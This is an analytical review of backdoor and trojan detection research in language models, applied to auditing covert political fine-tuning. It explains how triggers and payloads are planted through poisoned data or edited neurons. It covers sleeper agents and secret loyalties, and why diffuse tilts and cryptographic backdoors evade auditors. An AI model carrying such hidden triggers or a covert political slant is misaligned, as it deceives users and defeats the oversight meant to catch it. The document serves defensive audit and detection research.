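# What backdoor and trojan detection research shows about finding covert political fine-tuning in language models

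## Backdoors, political fine-tuning and what an auditor is looking for

Covert political fine-tuning is further training in which a language model's developer or owner deliberately shifts the model's political behaviour without disclosing it, perhaps to favour a party, a government or an ideology. Most experience with finding hidden behaviour comes from research on backdoors, where a secret cue in the input triggers a fixed bad behaviour. How far that experience applies to political fine-tuning depends on how similar the two kinds of alteration are and on what an auditor wants to know.

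A language model consists mostly of weights, which are large tables of numbers set by training on text. The weights stay the same between conversations. When a user types a prompt, the computer passes it through these tables layer by layer, producing intermediate numbers called activations that differ with every prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a working model on a further, usually much smaller, set of examples. If W₀ is one of the tables before fine-tuning and W is the same table afterward, the difference ΔW = W − W₀ is the change fine-tuning made to that table. Most fine-tuning is innocent, such as teaching a model tax law or training it to answer politely, but ΔW has no label stating its purpose.

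### What a backdoor is

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a string of characters, a topic, a date, a style of writing or a kind of user.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small example. An attacker fine-tunes a model to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, however, the attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target answer to agree with the user's suggestion. After training, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima without the phrase and Quito with it. The phrase is the trigger, and the agreement with the user is what Khilar and others call the payload. A tester who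 does not know the trigger would have to guess it, and it may consist of several tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about fifty thousand.

*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes the general method for planting a backdoor. The attacker starts with N clean training examples, inserts a chosen trigger into M of them, where M is much smaller than N, and usually changes the desired answer as well. The ratio M/N is the poisoned fraction. Attackers usually plant backdoors by training on poisoned data, but Microsoft researchers implanted one without any retraining by rewriting fewer than ten neurons that the model hardly used, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). In one of their examples, the trigger was a change of date. A language model whose backdoor survives ordinary safety training is called a sleeper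 agent, after experiments at the AI company Anthropic.

### From a fixed string to a diffuse tilt

A political alteration to a model may or may not be a backdoor. Three examples, each benefiting the fictional Harbour Party, show the range.

In the first case, the model treats all parties evenly unless the prompt contains the string "grey heron 41", in which case it ends its answer by recommending a vote for Harbour. This is a classic backdoor. In the second, the model is even-handed about everything except the Harbour Party's leader. When a user asks about her, it omits a corruption inquiry, though it would mention such an inquiry for any other politician. This is a conditional slant, a political bias that appears only for certain topics, people or users. In the third, the model gives the Harbour position the kinder wording in 55 answers out of 100, up from 50 before tuning, whether the question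 concerns taxes, schools or fishing quotas. This is a diffuse tilt, a small political shift spread over many answers, with no trigger.

For any prompt x, let p(x) be the probability that the untuned model's answer favours Harbour, q(x) the same probability for the tuned model, and d(x) = q(x) − p(x) the shift. With the heron string, d(x) is close to 1 on a tiny set of prompts that nobody types by accident, and zero elsewhere. With the slant about the leader, it is large on a set of prompts that ordinary users type every day. With the tilt, it is about 0.05 on almost every prompt that involves politics.

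Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, place their own work on a similar range. They study secret loyalties, hidden dispositions to serve the interests of one person, organisation or state, and define the narrow kind as a measurable increase in the probability of outputs favouring that party, which occurs only when some activation condition holds. Take away the condition and, in the political case, a diffuse tilt is what remains. (Their own models went much further than kind wording: they encouraged users with extreme views towards violence on a politician's behalf.)

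There is no sharp line between a backdoor and a general slant. A topic can serve as a trigger, so one could describe the slant about the Harbour leader as a backdoor with a very common trigger. The important practical difference is how often ordinary use sets off the behaviour, and anyone tampering with a model faces a trade-off. Banerjee, who writes on AI integrity for the compute policy team at the think tank IAPS, argues that a backdoor that fires in many contexts will probably be found in testing before release, while one that fires only on an obscure phrase stays hidden but reaches few people. An obscure phrase is nearly useless to someone who wants to sway an electorate, unless they can also plant it in documents the model will read. This gives auditors some reason to expect covert political tuning to look more like a general slant than a narrowly triggered backdoor, and backdoor research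 has studied general slants least.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) treats political bias as inconsistency, in which a model adds caveats to only one side's claims or scrutinises one side's ideas harder. Each such choice is defensible on its own, and the pattern shows only when many are taken together. The paper calls this covert political bias, where "covert" describes how the bias appears to a reader, whatever its origin. Covert political fine-tuning is narrower because it also requires that somebody introduced the bias deliberately and kept quiet about it.

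### Five questions for an auditor

People who commission an audit of a suspect model may want to know whether anyone altered the model, what they altered, which way the model leans, whether the change was deliberate, or who made it.

Backdoor research mostly shows whether a model was altered and what the alteration was. On the capital-cities model, Khilar's method ranked "ledger", a piece of the real trigger, first out of 49,152 candidates. An auditor with that clue can try likely completions and confirm the backdoor within minutes. There is no equivalent way to confirm the alteration in a model that says Harbour-friendly things slightly too often.

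Opinion tests and comparisons of answers can show which way a model leans, but not whether someone has tampered with it, because models also lean without tampering. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) compared seven models in 14 languages and found that the larger ones were further towards the libertarian left than the smaller ones, and that this leaning was strongest with English prompts. Finding an alteration does not establish a lean either, since every fine-tuned model differs from its starting point.

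It is even harder to establish from the model alone whether a change was deliberate. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) cites a result that backdoors cannot be distinguished from naturally occurring features of the training data without further assumptions about the attack. Banerjee describes a case in which Grok 4, a model trained on data from the social network X, dropped its safeguards when a user typed "!Pliny". This happened because a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had posted so many jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) on X. It worked like a backdoor, but as far as Banerjee knows, nobody had planned it. A political tilt of five points is more ambiguous, because it could come from an owner's instruction or from newspaper articles that an engineer chose for their prose.

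The closest technical work to identifying who was responsible traces bad behaviour back to training data. CodeTracer, a system described in Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026), starts from insecure code that a model has produced and searches the fine-tuning data for the examples that taught it. In tests on more than a million Python files, it missed fewer than 3% of the planted examples. It produces a list of files, so someone must still find out how those files got into the data. It also needs a plainly bad output to start from. The heron string would supply one once somebody had found it, but the tilt never would.

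### What the auditor can get at

Which of these questions an auditor can take on depends on access, of which there are four kinds.

An auditor with only chat access, often called black-box access, can send prompts and read the answers. Outsiders have only this kind of access to most commercial models. An auditor who has the weights (white-box access) can also inspect them directly, read the model's activations and search systematically for inputs that cause odd behaviour.

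A reference model is one the auditor believes to be clean, usually the model the suspect's owner started from. Khilar's auditor needs the suspect's weights, the original model and about five ordinary fine-tunes of that original, which show what harmless tuning looks like. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft, quoted by Help Net Security on the implanted neurons, says reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. But a reference model is also useful to an auditor who can only chat with the suspect. *Friend or Foe?* (2026), a study of models under Russian disinformation, proposes giving a regionally fine-tuned model and its base identical prompts and using the difference between their answers as a direct measure of the ideology the tuning added. In the notation above, that difference is an estimate of d(x), and it includes every effect of the tuning on the model's politics,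 intended or not.

The fourth kind of access is to the training data, where an auditor can look for the poisoned examples. Lamerton and Roger had much more success examining the data than talking to their models.

Backdoor research often assumes that a developer is defending a model against an outsider, such as someone who put poisoned data in a public code repository. In covert political fine-tuning, the suspect is the developer or owner, who holds the training data, the reference model and, if the model is closed, the weights. Because the suspect has the most reason to withhold these, detection results that assume access to them are less useful to an outside auditor.

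### How researchers score detection

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the fraction of prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour, and clean accuracy is the fraction of ordinary prompts it answers correctly. Khilar's backdoored models have an attack success rate near 1.00, and their clean accuracy stays at about 0.88. A diffuse tilt has no attack success rate because it has no trigger. The nearest equivalent is the average of d(x) over political prompts, which is five percentage points in the Harbour example.

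Other numbers describe the detector. The true positive rate is the share of tampered cases it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases it wrongly flags. A case can be a single input or a whole model, so it is important to check which one is being counted. *ConfGuard* (2025), a defence that monitors a model's output as it runs, reports how many triggered prompts it catches and how many clean ones it flags. Khilar counts whole models, and reports that one version of the statistic flagged 2 of 6 clean models and an improved version flagged 0 of 6. With so few models, the improvement is suggestive at best, since 0 of 6 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with an actual false positive rate of nearly 40%.

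When tampering is rare, most of the models a detector flags may be clean. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 have been tampered with, and that a detector catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the clean ones. It will flag about 50 clean models, so roughly five in six flagged models will be clean. Some proposals don't include error rates. When Microsoft recommended that AI agents audit model weights, Kevin Kirkwood of the security firm Exabeam objected that the company had given no detection rates, false positive rates or costs, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*.

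Most detectors produce a score and leave the user to choose the threshold above which a case is treated as suspicious. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUC), summarises the score without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random tampered case scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Khilar cites earlier work in which the AUROC of a classifier that examines model weights fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights) to 0.65 at 7 billion. The thresholds also did not transfer between model sizes, a problem that a high AUROC can hide.

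### Whether backdoor results carry over

There are good reasons to expect backdoor detection methods to work on political fine-tuning too. A political tilt changes the weights just as a backdoor does, so methods that compare a suspect model with its reference could detect it. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* found that simple linear methods can decode political leaning from a model's internal components, and that altering those components shifts its answers. A tilt is also always active, so Banerjee considers systematic ideological bias relatively easy to detect, because evaluators can keep asking about sensitive topics until it shows. In *Don't Change My View* (2025), general political questions were enough to reveal that a model had hidden instructions to think like a believer in a conspiracy theory, although none of the questions mentioned the theory. However, that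 model was steered by written instructions, not fine-tuning.

However, much of the best backdoor detection exploits the trigger. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) searches for input that seizes the model's attention and collapses its output into a set response, and it works best when that response is fixed. A political tilt involves no such input or set response. Scans of the weights can look for large changes in a few places, whereas legitimate tuning alters weights "broadly and diffusely", as ITPro quotes Microsoft. Political fine-tuning would presumably do the same, and so look like legitimate tuning. Repeated questioning also solves the problem less readily than Banerjee suggests. The evaluations he mentions test for blatant bias, and an auditor who measures a slight lean still needs to know how the model would have answered without political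 tuning.

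## The statistics of finding a rare trigger and finding a small tilt

An auditor may never type a rare trigger. A small tilt affects nearly every political answer, but no single answer reveals it, and measuring it requires some idea of how the model would have answered without the fine-tuning. Elementary statistics is enough to show how hard each is to find. The Harbour Party figures below are illustrative calculations using round numbers, not measurements of real models.

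### Sampling for a trigger

Suppose that a backdoor fires on a fraction f of the prompts an auditor might send. If the prompts are independent, each one misses the trigger with probability 1 − f, and n of them all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a test needs about 3/f prompts, where f is the fraction of prompts that produce the behaviour. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) does this calculation for harmful outputs of any kind and gets 299,572 prompts for a behaviour that appears once in 100,000. Even a test with 100,000 prompts would miss it 37% of the time. The largest of the eight public test sets Kaur examined, with 2,100 prompts, would miss it 98% of the time.

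If 520 prompts produce no hit, the auditor can still be 95% confident that the behaviour appears in fewer than about one in 174 prompts of the kind tested. This upper bound doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt, and somebody who plants a secret string will choose one that test sets don't contain.

Even one in 100,000 may be too optimistic. If the trigger were two particular tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the tester tried pairs at random, f would be one in 2.5 billion and n about 7.5 billion. Nobody will find such a trigger by random sampling, so auditors have to search for it. In one of Kaur's illustrative cases, a red-team campaign (a deliberate, adaptive attempt to make a model misbehave) succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts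 to match that, if unsafe models misbehaved on one prompt in 1,000 and safe ones half as often. But if the campaign also succeeded against 90% of safe models, its failure would not change the odds.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises a hit. An answer that ends by recommending a vote for Harbour is unmistakable, but an answer about the party's leader may omit the corruption inquiry by chance. Suppose that one political prompt in 200 concerns her, and that tuning cut the rate at which the model's answers about her mention the inquiry from 80% to 40%. About 600 random political prompts give a 95% chance of including at least one about her. Establishing the drop takes about 20 answers about her from both the tuned model and the original, which requires about 4,000 random political prompts per model. An auditor who already suspects that the tuning concerns her can ask about her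 directly, using only about 20 prompts per model.

### Measuring a tilt against a reference model

With a diffuse tilt every political prompt is a hit, and the problem is noise. Let d be the average shift and s the standard deviation of the scores of individual answers. If the auditor collects n answers from each model and compares the averages, the difference has a standard error of s√(2/n). A common design accepts a false alarm 5% of the time and asks for an 80% chance of catching a real shift. This requires d to be about 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 set the threshold and 0.84 make sure that a real shift clears it four times in five. Writing these two numbers as z_a and z_b and solving for n gives

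n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d².

An answer scores 1 if it favours Harbour and 0 if it doesn't. When a model is close to evenly split, s is about 0.5, so the five-point Harbour tilt is a tenth of a standard deviation and n is about 1,570 answers per model. The total for both models is roughly a hundredth of the number needed to find the one-in-100,000 trigger. However, the number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the tilt, so a one-point tilt would take about 39,000 from each model.

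These counts assume independent prompts. Ten paraphrases of a question about fishing quotas provide mostly the same information, since a model that favours Harbour in the first will probably do so in the rest. If prompts come in groups of m, with correlation ρ between answers in the same group, n answers carry as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the Harbour audit needs about 2,980 answers per model instead of 1,570. Real correlations can be higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, so its 2,400 answers carried as much information as about 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that the correct standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage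 was three times the naive one.

An auditor with both models can recover much of this loss by giving them the same prompts and analysing the difference on each one. Any tendency for fishing questions to favour Harbour in both models then cancels out. By Miller's formula, pairing multiplies the required n by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts, so a correlation of 0.5 would cut n from 1,570 to 785. A tuned model and its original will often correlate more strongly than that. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can. Repeating the same questions is less useful, because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers but not the luck of which questions the auditor picked.

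Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, made such a comparison, though not on politics. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then asked 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, about whether the model would seek resources or powers its task did not need. The analysis treats the question, not the paraphrase, as the independent unit. Where the model gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, the test could detect a shift of about 3 percentage points. Where answers varied more, the smallest detectable shift was between 6.5 and 11 points, and detecting a 5-point shift would have taken 50 to 140 questions. Political answers near an even split vary as much as yes-or-no answers can, so the figures for more varied answers are the better guide to detecting a political tilt.

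Kaplan also compared each model with itself, which should show no difference. On these questions, the 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. But the same untouched model varied by up to about 3 points across server instances. That is more than half the size of the Harbour tilt, and more prompts won't remove this error.

The choice of reference also matters, because fine-tuning of any sort can move a model's behaviour. Kaplan's main reference was therefore a copy of the model tuned only on correct medical advice. The political equivalent would be a copy tuned on all of the owner's data except the partisan part, and usually only the owner could make one. Test settings can also mask a shift. When three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, one model's answers moved by about 1 point if it reasoned before answering and by 30 points if it did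 not. It is not known whether reasoning would mask a political shift in the same way, but running the comparison with and without reasoning takes little extra work.

An outsider without the original model can compare a new batch of answers with an earlier batch from the same service, as the test in *Don't Change My View* does. This catches a change made between the two dates but misses a tilt that was there at launch, since both batches contain it. The paper also warns that repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. At its 5% threshold, an auditor who checked an unaltered model every week for a year would have a 93% chance of at least one.

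### Judging a model on its own

Suppose now that the auditor has only the suspect. Clean models already lean in different directions, because their makers chose different data and trained them differently. Let t be the standard deviation of lean among clean models, assume that the leans follow a bell curve, and let tuning add d. If one picks a tuned model and a clean one at random, the gap between their leans has mean d and standard deviation t√2, so the tuned one leans further with probability

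AUROC = Φ(d / (t√2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This is 0.76 when d = t and 0.64 when d = t/2.

Using more prompts hardly improves detection. If t and d are both five points, 100 prompts per model give an AUROC of 0.69, 1,570 give 0.75, and an unlimited number give 0.76. The remaining error comes from real differences among clean models. With more prompts, the auditor can measure those differences more precisely but doesn't learn which ones somebody intended.

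To act on the score, the auditor has to set a threshold. The table assumes that 5% of clean models exceed this threshold, that the auditor measures each model's lean perfectly, and that an owner has tuned one model in every 100 towards Harbour.

| Size of the tilt | AUROC | Tuned models caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| t/2 | 0.64 | 13% | 2% |
| t | 0.76 | 26% | 5% |
| 2t | 0.92 | 64% | 11% |
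| 3t | 0.98 | 91% | 16% |

The values in the last column are low even for huge tilts because tuned models are so rare. The comparison with a reference model has the same problem. If it detected 80% of tuned models with a 5% false alarm rate, about 14% of its alarms would be correct. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of them to be correct.

If false alarms come from sampling noise, a second test with new prompts can make the comparison with a reference useful, because the noise will differ. About 72% of the models flagged twice would really be tuned. Without a reference, a second test would only measure an untuned model's lean again. False alarm rates therefore matter at least as much as detection rates, yet Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that almost all backdoor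 defences report results only on backdoored models.

The auditor has some control over t. Clean models may differ widely on taxation but hardly at all in how they describe Harbour's fishing policy. If an auditor guesses who benefits and finds questions on which t is two points instead of five, a five-point tilt becomes 2.5t and the same threshold catches about 80% of tuned models. Knowing who owns the model will often suggest a guess. But the tuning must show up on those questions, and an auditor who tries many sets of questions until one looks odd will get false alarms again.

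### The contrast inside a backdoored model

An auditor who has a backdoored model's trigger can ask the same question with and without it and compare two answers from the same weights. Any innocent lean is present in both answers and cancels, so t drops out. The auditor can also repeat the experiment as often as they like, which is why a recovered trigger is such convincing evidence.

A diffuse tilt affects every prompt, so no prompt shows how the model would behave without it. The auditor can observe q(x), how often the suspect favours Harbour, but to calculate the tilt, d(x) = q(x) − p(x), they also need p(x), the rate before tuning, which comes from a model they don't have. A suspect that favours Harbour 55% of the time could be an even-handed model that someone tuned by five points or an untuned model that always leaned that way. Both would give the same answers, so no number of prompts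 to the suspect can separate them. The comparison has to come from the original model, an earlier version, a population of other models, or the training data.

An auditor can still make some comparisons within a tilted model, such as swapping "Harbour" for a rival party's name to see whether the treatment changes. But this measures lean, which clean models have too. A conditional slant allows a comparison more like the one between a backdoored model's behaviour with and without its trigger. If the model mentions corruption inquiries into every politician except Harbour's leader, the other politicians serve as a control group, though a rough one, because her inquiry may have had less press coverage in the training data.

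Even a sharp internal contrast does not prove tampering. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models to test methods of finding triggers. They point out that a clean model will switch to Spanish when the prompt contains "Respond Spanish:", and that this is mechanically much like a backdoor. Clean models contain countless such switches, including natural trojans, which are harmful switches that no attacker planted. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do. An auditor looking for a politically motivated backdoor at least has a short list of likely aims.

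### What the impossibility theorems cover

The calculations so far assume that detection only requires enough samples, but for some backdoors no feasible number is enough. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about a dishonest party who trains a classifier for someone else. The first concerns an auditor who can only query the classifier. The trainer can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient auditor, even one who can also query the original, will find a single input on which the two differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption.

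The second result holds even when the auditor also has the weights and the training data. It is much narrower, covering certain networks with one hidden layer, and it assumes that particular problems about lattices, or about finding sparse patterns in random data, are hard to solve. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has since extended undetectability to a restricted class of deeper networks, where an auditor with unlimited computing power still could not reliably tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

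These cryptographic guarantees don't protect a tilt that is visible in ordinary answers. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition requires that the inputs that trigger an undetectable backdoor make up a vanishing share of ordinary data, and a tilt that changes five political answers in 100 fails that condition. Querying the original model doesn't help an auditor find a backdoor of their first kind, but it is enough to detect the Harbour tilt in a few thousand answers. An owner who tilts a model therefore has to rely on nobody else having the original.

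A theorem from Pichler and colleagues is more relevant to political tuning. They treat detection as deciding whether a model's training data all came from a clean source or someone replaced part of it. They prove that when the range of possible training examples is unlimited, every detector does no better than chance on some combination of clean data and attack. Their finite version of the theorem rules out a detector that works against every attacker for all but the smallest data sets they considered. The formal set-up doesn't require a trigger, so it covers a batch of partisan articles as well as a batch of poisoned examples. The theorem doesn't rule out detectors that assume something about the attacker, so an auditor of political tuning would have to say in advance what kind of tuning they are looking for.

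In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask when a defender can succeed if it only has to recognise a trigger as it arrives. In their game, an attacker starts with a clean function, receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger, and must change the function's answer on that input while changing at most a fraction ε of answers overall. The defender then sees either the clean function with an ordinary input or the altered function with its trigger, and must say which. The trigger has to be random because, if attackers could choose their own, the clean and altered functions could swap roles and the defender would have no basis for telling them apart.

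A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time exactly when ε is far smaller than 1/V. V is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions of the given type can label yes or no in every possible combination. A defender with realistic computing power can still win for any type of function that is efficiently learnable from examples, but not for the class of all circuits of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and strong methods of scrambling code exist.

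The defender in this game is given a function that may be clean or altered, and has no known clean copy to compare it with. The winning strategy therefore uses a sample of the function's answers to other inputs to predict its answer to the input in question. The defender compares the prediction with the actual answer, repeats this with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote. This works because nearly all of the sampled answers are unaltered. In the proof, each sample can hold only about 1/(5ε) answers, where ε is the fraction altered, before altered ones become too likely to spoil it. The Harbour tilt changes at least one political answer in 20, so ε is at least 0.05 and a sample can hold at most about four answers, far too few to learn a model's politics from. The defender would also have no special input to flag at the end.

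Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since shown that the impossibility results don't apply to the most common kind of backdoor, which enters a model through poisoned training labels. If training installs such a backdoor, the training procedure has learned the rule that separates triggered from ordinary inputs. A defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, attack success and recovery of the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule computationally hard. This is consistent with the earlier theorems, in which the attacker instead tampers with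 the randomness of training or chooses the function directly.

Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a rule, not detecting that one exists, and it assumes the labelled examples are already available. Collecting them brings back the sampling problem, because somebody first has to see the backdoor fire. The result also doesn't apply to an owner who edits the weights by hand. It could help most with a conditional slant, whose topic comes up in everyday use, but not with a diffuse tilt, which has no such rule to recover. An auditor who had gathered enough slanted and unslanted answers about politicians could train a model to predict which names set off the slant, and might discover that Harbour's leader was not the only one.

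## Trojan-detection contests and the TrojAI programme

Pichler and colleagues' theorem does not rule out detectors that assume something about the attacker, and trojan-detection contests provide such an assumption. The organisers train many models, plant trojans of a chosen kind in about half of them, and record which ones. They release some of the models with labels so that entrants can develop detectors, then run the finished detectors on models the entrants have never seen. Usually the detector must estimate the probability that each model contains a trojan. In some contests, entrants are told that a model has trojans and must recover the triggers.

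### How TrojAI worked

The largest of these efforts was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. IARPA announced it in February 2019, and teams from universities and companies began work in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with trojans. The smallest had a few layers and the largest were language models with 9 billion parameters. The programme assumed that a buyer receives a finished model from an outside supplier and never sees the training data. An outside auditor who has the weights of a model suspected of covert political fine-tuning is in much the same position.

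The first TrojAI round, in June 2020, used image classifiers that misclassified a traffic sign when the image contained a coloured polygon. Later rounds covered language tasks, object detection, game-playing agents and malware detectors, and in 2024 the programme added large language models. In most rounds NIST published one set of labelled models, kept a second set for testing, and held back a third to check whether teams had used repeated submissions to tailor their detectors to the second. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software, which NIST ran without an internet connection or human help.

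NIST chose this arrangement partly to stop people from finding trojans by reading the models' answers. That makes sense for a programme meant to develop automatic tools, but reading answers is the obvious way to look for political bias, so TrojAI provides little evidence about that method.

### Weight analysis

The teams settled on two kinds of method, weight analysis and trigger inversion. A weight-analysis detector summarises each table of weights with numbers such as the mean, the spread and the extremes, without prompting the suspect model. A classifier learns from labelled models which patterns in these numbers go with trojans. In a 2023 round that tested question-answering models, one such detector reached an AUROC of 0.95.

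*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) presents a simpler version that feeds selected weights directly into a logistic regression. For the same 2023 round, Reese and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.97 for this method when it first subtracts the weights of a reference model, and 0.90 when it doesn't. The subtraction yields ΔW, the change that fine-tuning made. The reference improved the score on two other rounds but made little difference on three more. On one of those three, an object-detection round with varied data and model designs, the method barely beat guessing with or without the reference, while a trigger-inversion method scored 0.93.

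The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested weight analysis under harder conditions. The organisers designed the trojans to evade detection and trained their image classifiers from random starting weights. Two such networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so weight number 500 in one need not correspond to weight number 500 in the other. Sorting the weights within each table solved much of this problem, raising the linear method's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs. These scores come from labelled models that the researchers set aside, because the official test labels were unavailable. The contest was small, with at most 18 teams in the detection track according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), which compares several trojan contests.

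An auditor looking for political fine-tuning would avoid the ordering problem, because the suspect model and its original share a starting point. TrojAI's organisers found that tuning many models from one source made detection significantly easier for this reason. But the classifier learns any difference between the two labelled groups. To recognise political tuning, it would need many politically tuned models and many others that differ only in not having been trained on the political material. If the politically tuned models had also been trained for longer, the classifier might learn to detect the extra training instead.

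Detection also got worse as models grew, with the data and the type of trigger held fixed. A larger model has more places to hide a change, and the classifier has more features to sift but no more labelled examples to learn from. Reese and colleagues warn that other differences between the models may contribute to the trend. Even when weight analysis works, it produces only a suspicion score and can't show the buyer what the model does wrong, which an auditor would want to do when accusing an owner of political tampering.

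### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion starts from the misbehaviour and works backwards to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, the detector adjusts pixels in small steps that make the wrong label more likely. Words can't be adjusted in small steps, so PICCOLO, a detector from one of the TrojAI teams, replaces an unknown word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which it can adjust smoothly. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the words that end up with high probabilities. Strong sensitivity to one word of the trigger is enough, so PICCOLO doesn't need to find the exact trigger. Across 3,839 models, its AUROC was about 0.9.

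Reese and colleagues give the following scores for trigger inversion and closely related methods in the language rounds.

| Language round | Labelled models supplied | Test models | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 0.94 |
| Named entities, May 2021 | 192 | 384 | 0.92 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 120 | 360 | 0.92 |
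| Mixed tasks, January 2022 | 210 | 420 | 0.92 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score in the last row is less impressive than it looks because there were only 12 test models and their trojans were easy ones, in which a fixed phrase produces a fixed response. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", which training had reinforced so strongly that a model given only "mercury" would supply the other two words.

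One of the two teams with a perfect score used a detector called BAIT, which searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. It starts an answer with each token in the vocabulary, follows the likeliest continuations, and measures the probabilities the model assigns at each step. In ordinary text, several next words are often plausible, whereas in a memorised response the model assigns a high probability to almost every next token. In a wider test on 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, while five older search methods averaged 0.61. The planted responses in that test included a propaganda slogan, "Michael! He is the best!"

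If the owner friendly with the Harbour Party had trained a model to recite a fixed endorsement after "grey heron 41", BAIT would have a good chance of finding the endorsement without knowing the trigger phrase. Microsoft's scanner also depends on memorised material. A model that words its answers slightly more favourably to Harbour has no memorised response, so the search would find nothing.

TrojAI's organisers later built subtler trojans. When the trigger appeared, the model answered the question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for an invented product related to the question. It made up new adverts to suit each question rather than copying its training examples. With a political party in place of the product, this would be a realistic political backdoor. But the trigger-inversion scores cover only the fixed-phrase round, and Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional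 detection methods can't handle language models, because their triggers can be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

### How far detectors carried from one round to the next

NIST also tested whether the detectors had learned something general about trojans by running detectors built for each of three successive image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors for the December 2020 round did well on that round and poorly on the other two. Another team's detectors improved over time. Its February 2021 entries did well on their own round and on August 2020, and reasonably well on December 2020. All three rounds involved the same task, so the detectors that failed to transfer did so across a fairly small change.

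The same team's early entries for February 2021 did very well on the published models and badly on unseen ones, but later entries narrowed the gap. NIST found no sign that teams had learned the secret test models through repeated submissions, since scores on those models were no better than scores on the third set. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, though the benefit on the third set varied.

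A broader analysis found that detectors still worked well when model design and source data changed, but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. An owner who tunes a model for political reasons chooses those settings and has no reason to choose the ones a detector was designed for.

### Finding a trigger or finding the trigger

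The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge moved to language models and changed the task. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a single model, each tied to its own output, then gave entrants the outputs and asked for the triggers. They scored entries on recall, which measured how closely the submitted triggers resembled the planted ones, and on how reliably the submitted triggers produced the intended outputs.

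Many teams forced the intended outputs nearly 100% of the time, but recovering the planted triggers was much harder. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) puts the best recall at about 0.16, roughly what random sentences similar to the example triggers would score. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one entrant's search, which repeatedly swapped tokens to make the intended outputs more likely, produced them 98.7% of the time but had a recall of 0.167. Random sentences scored 0.14, because short phrases share a few words by accident.

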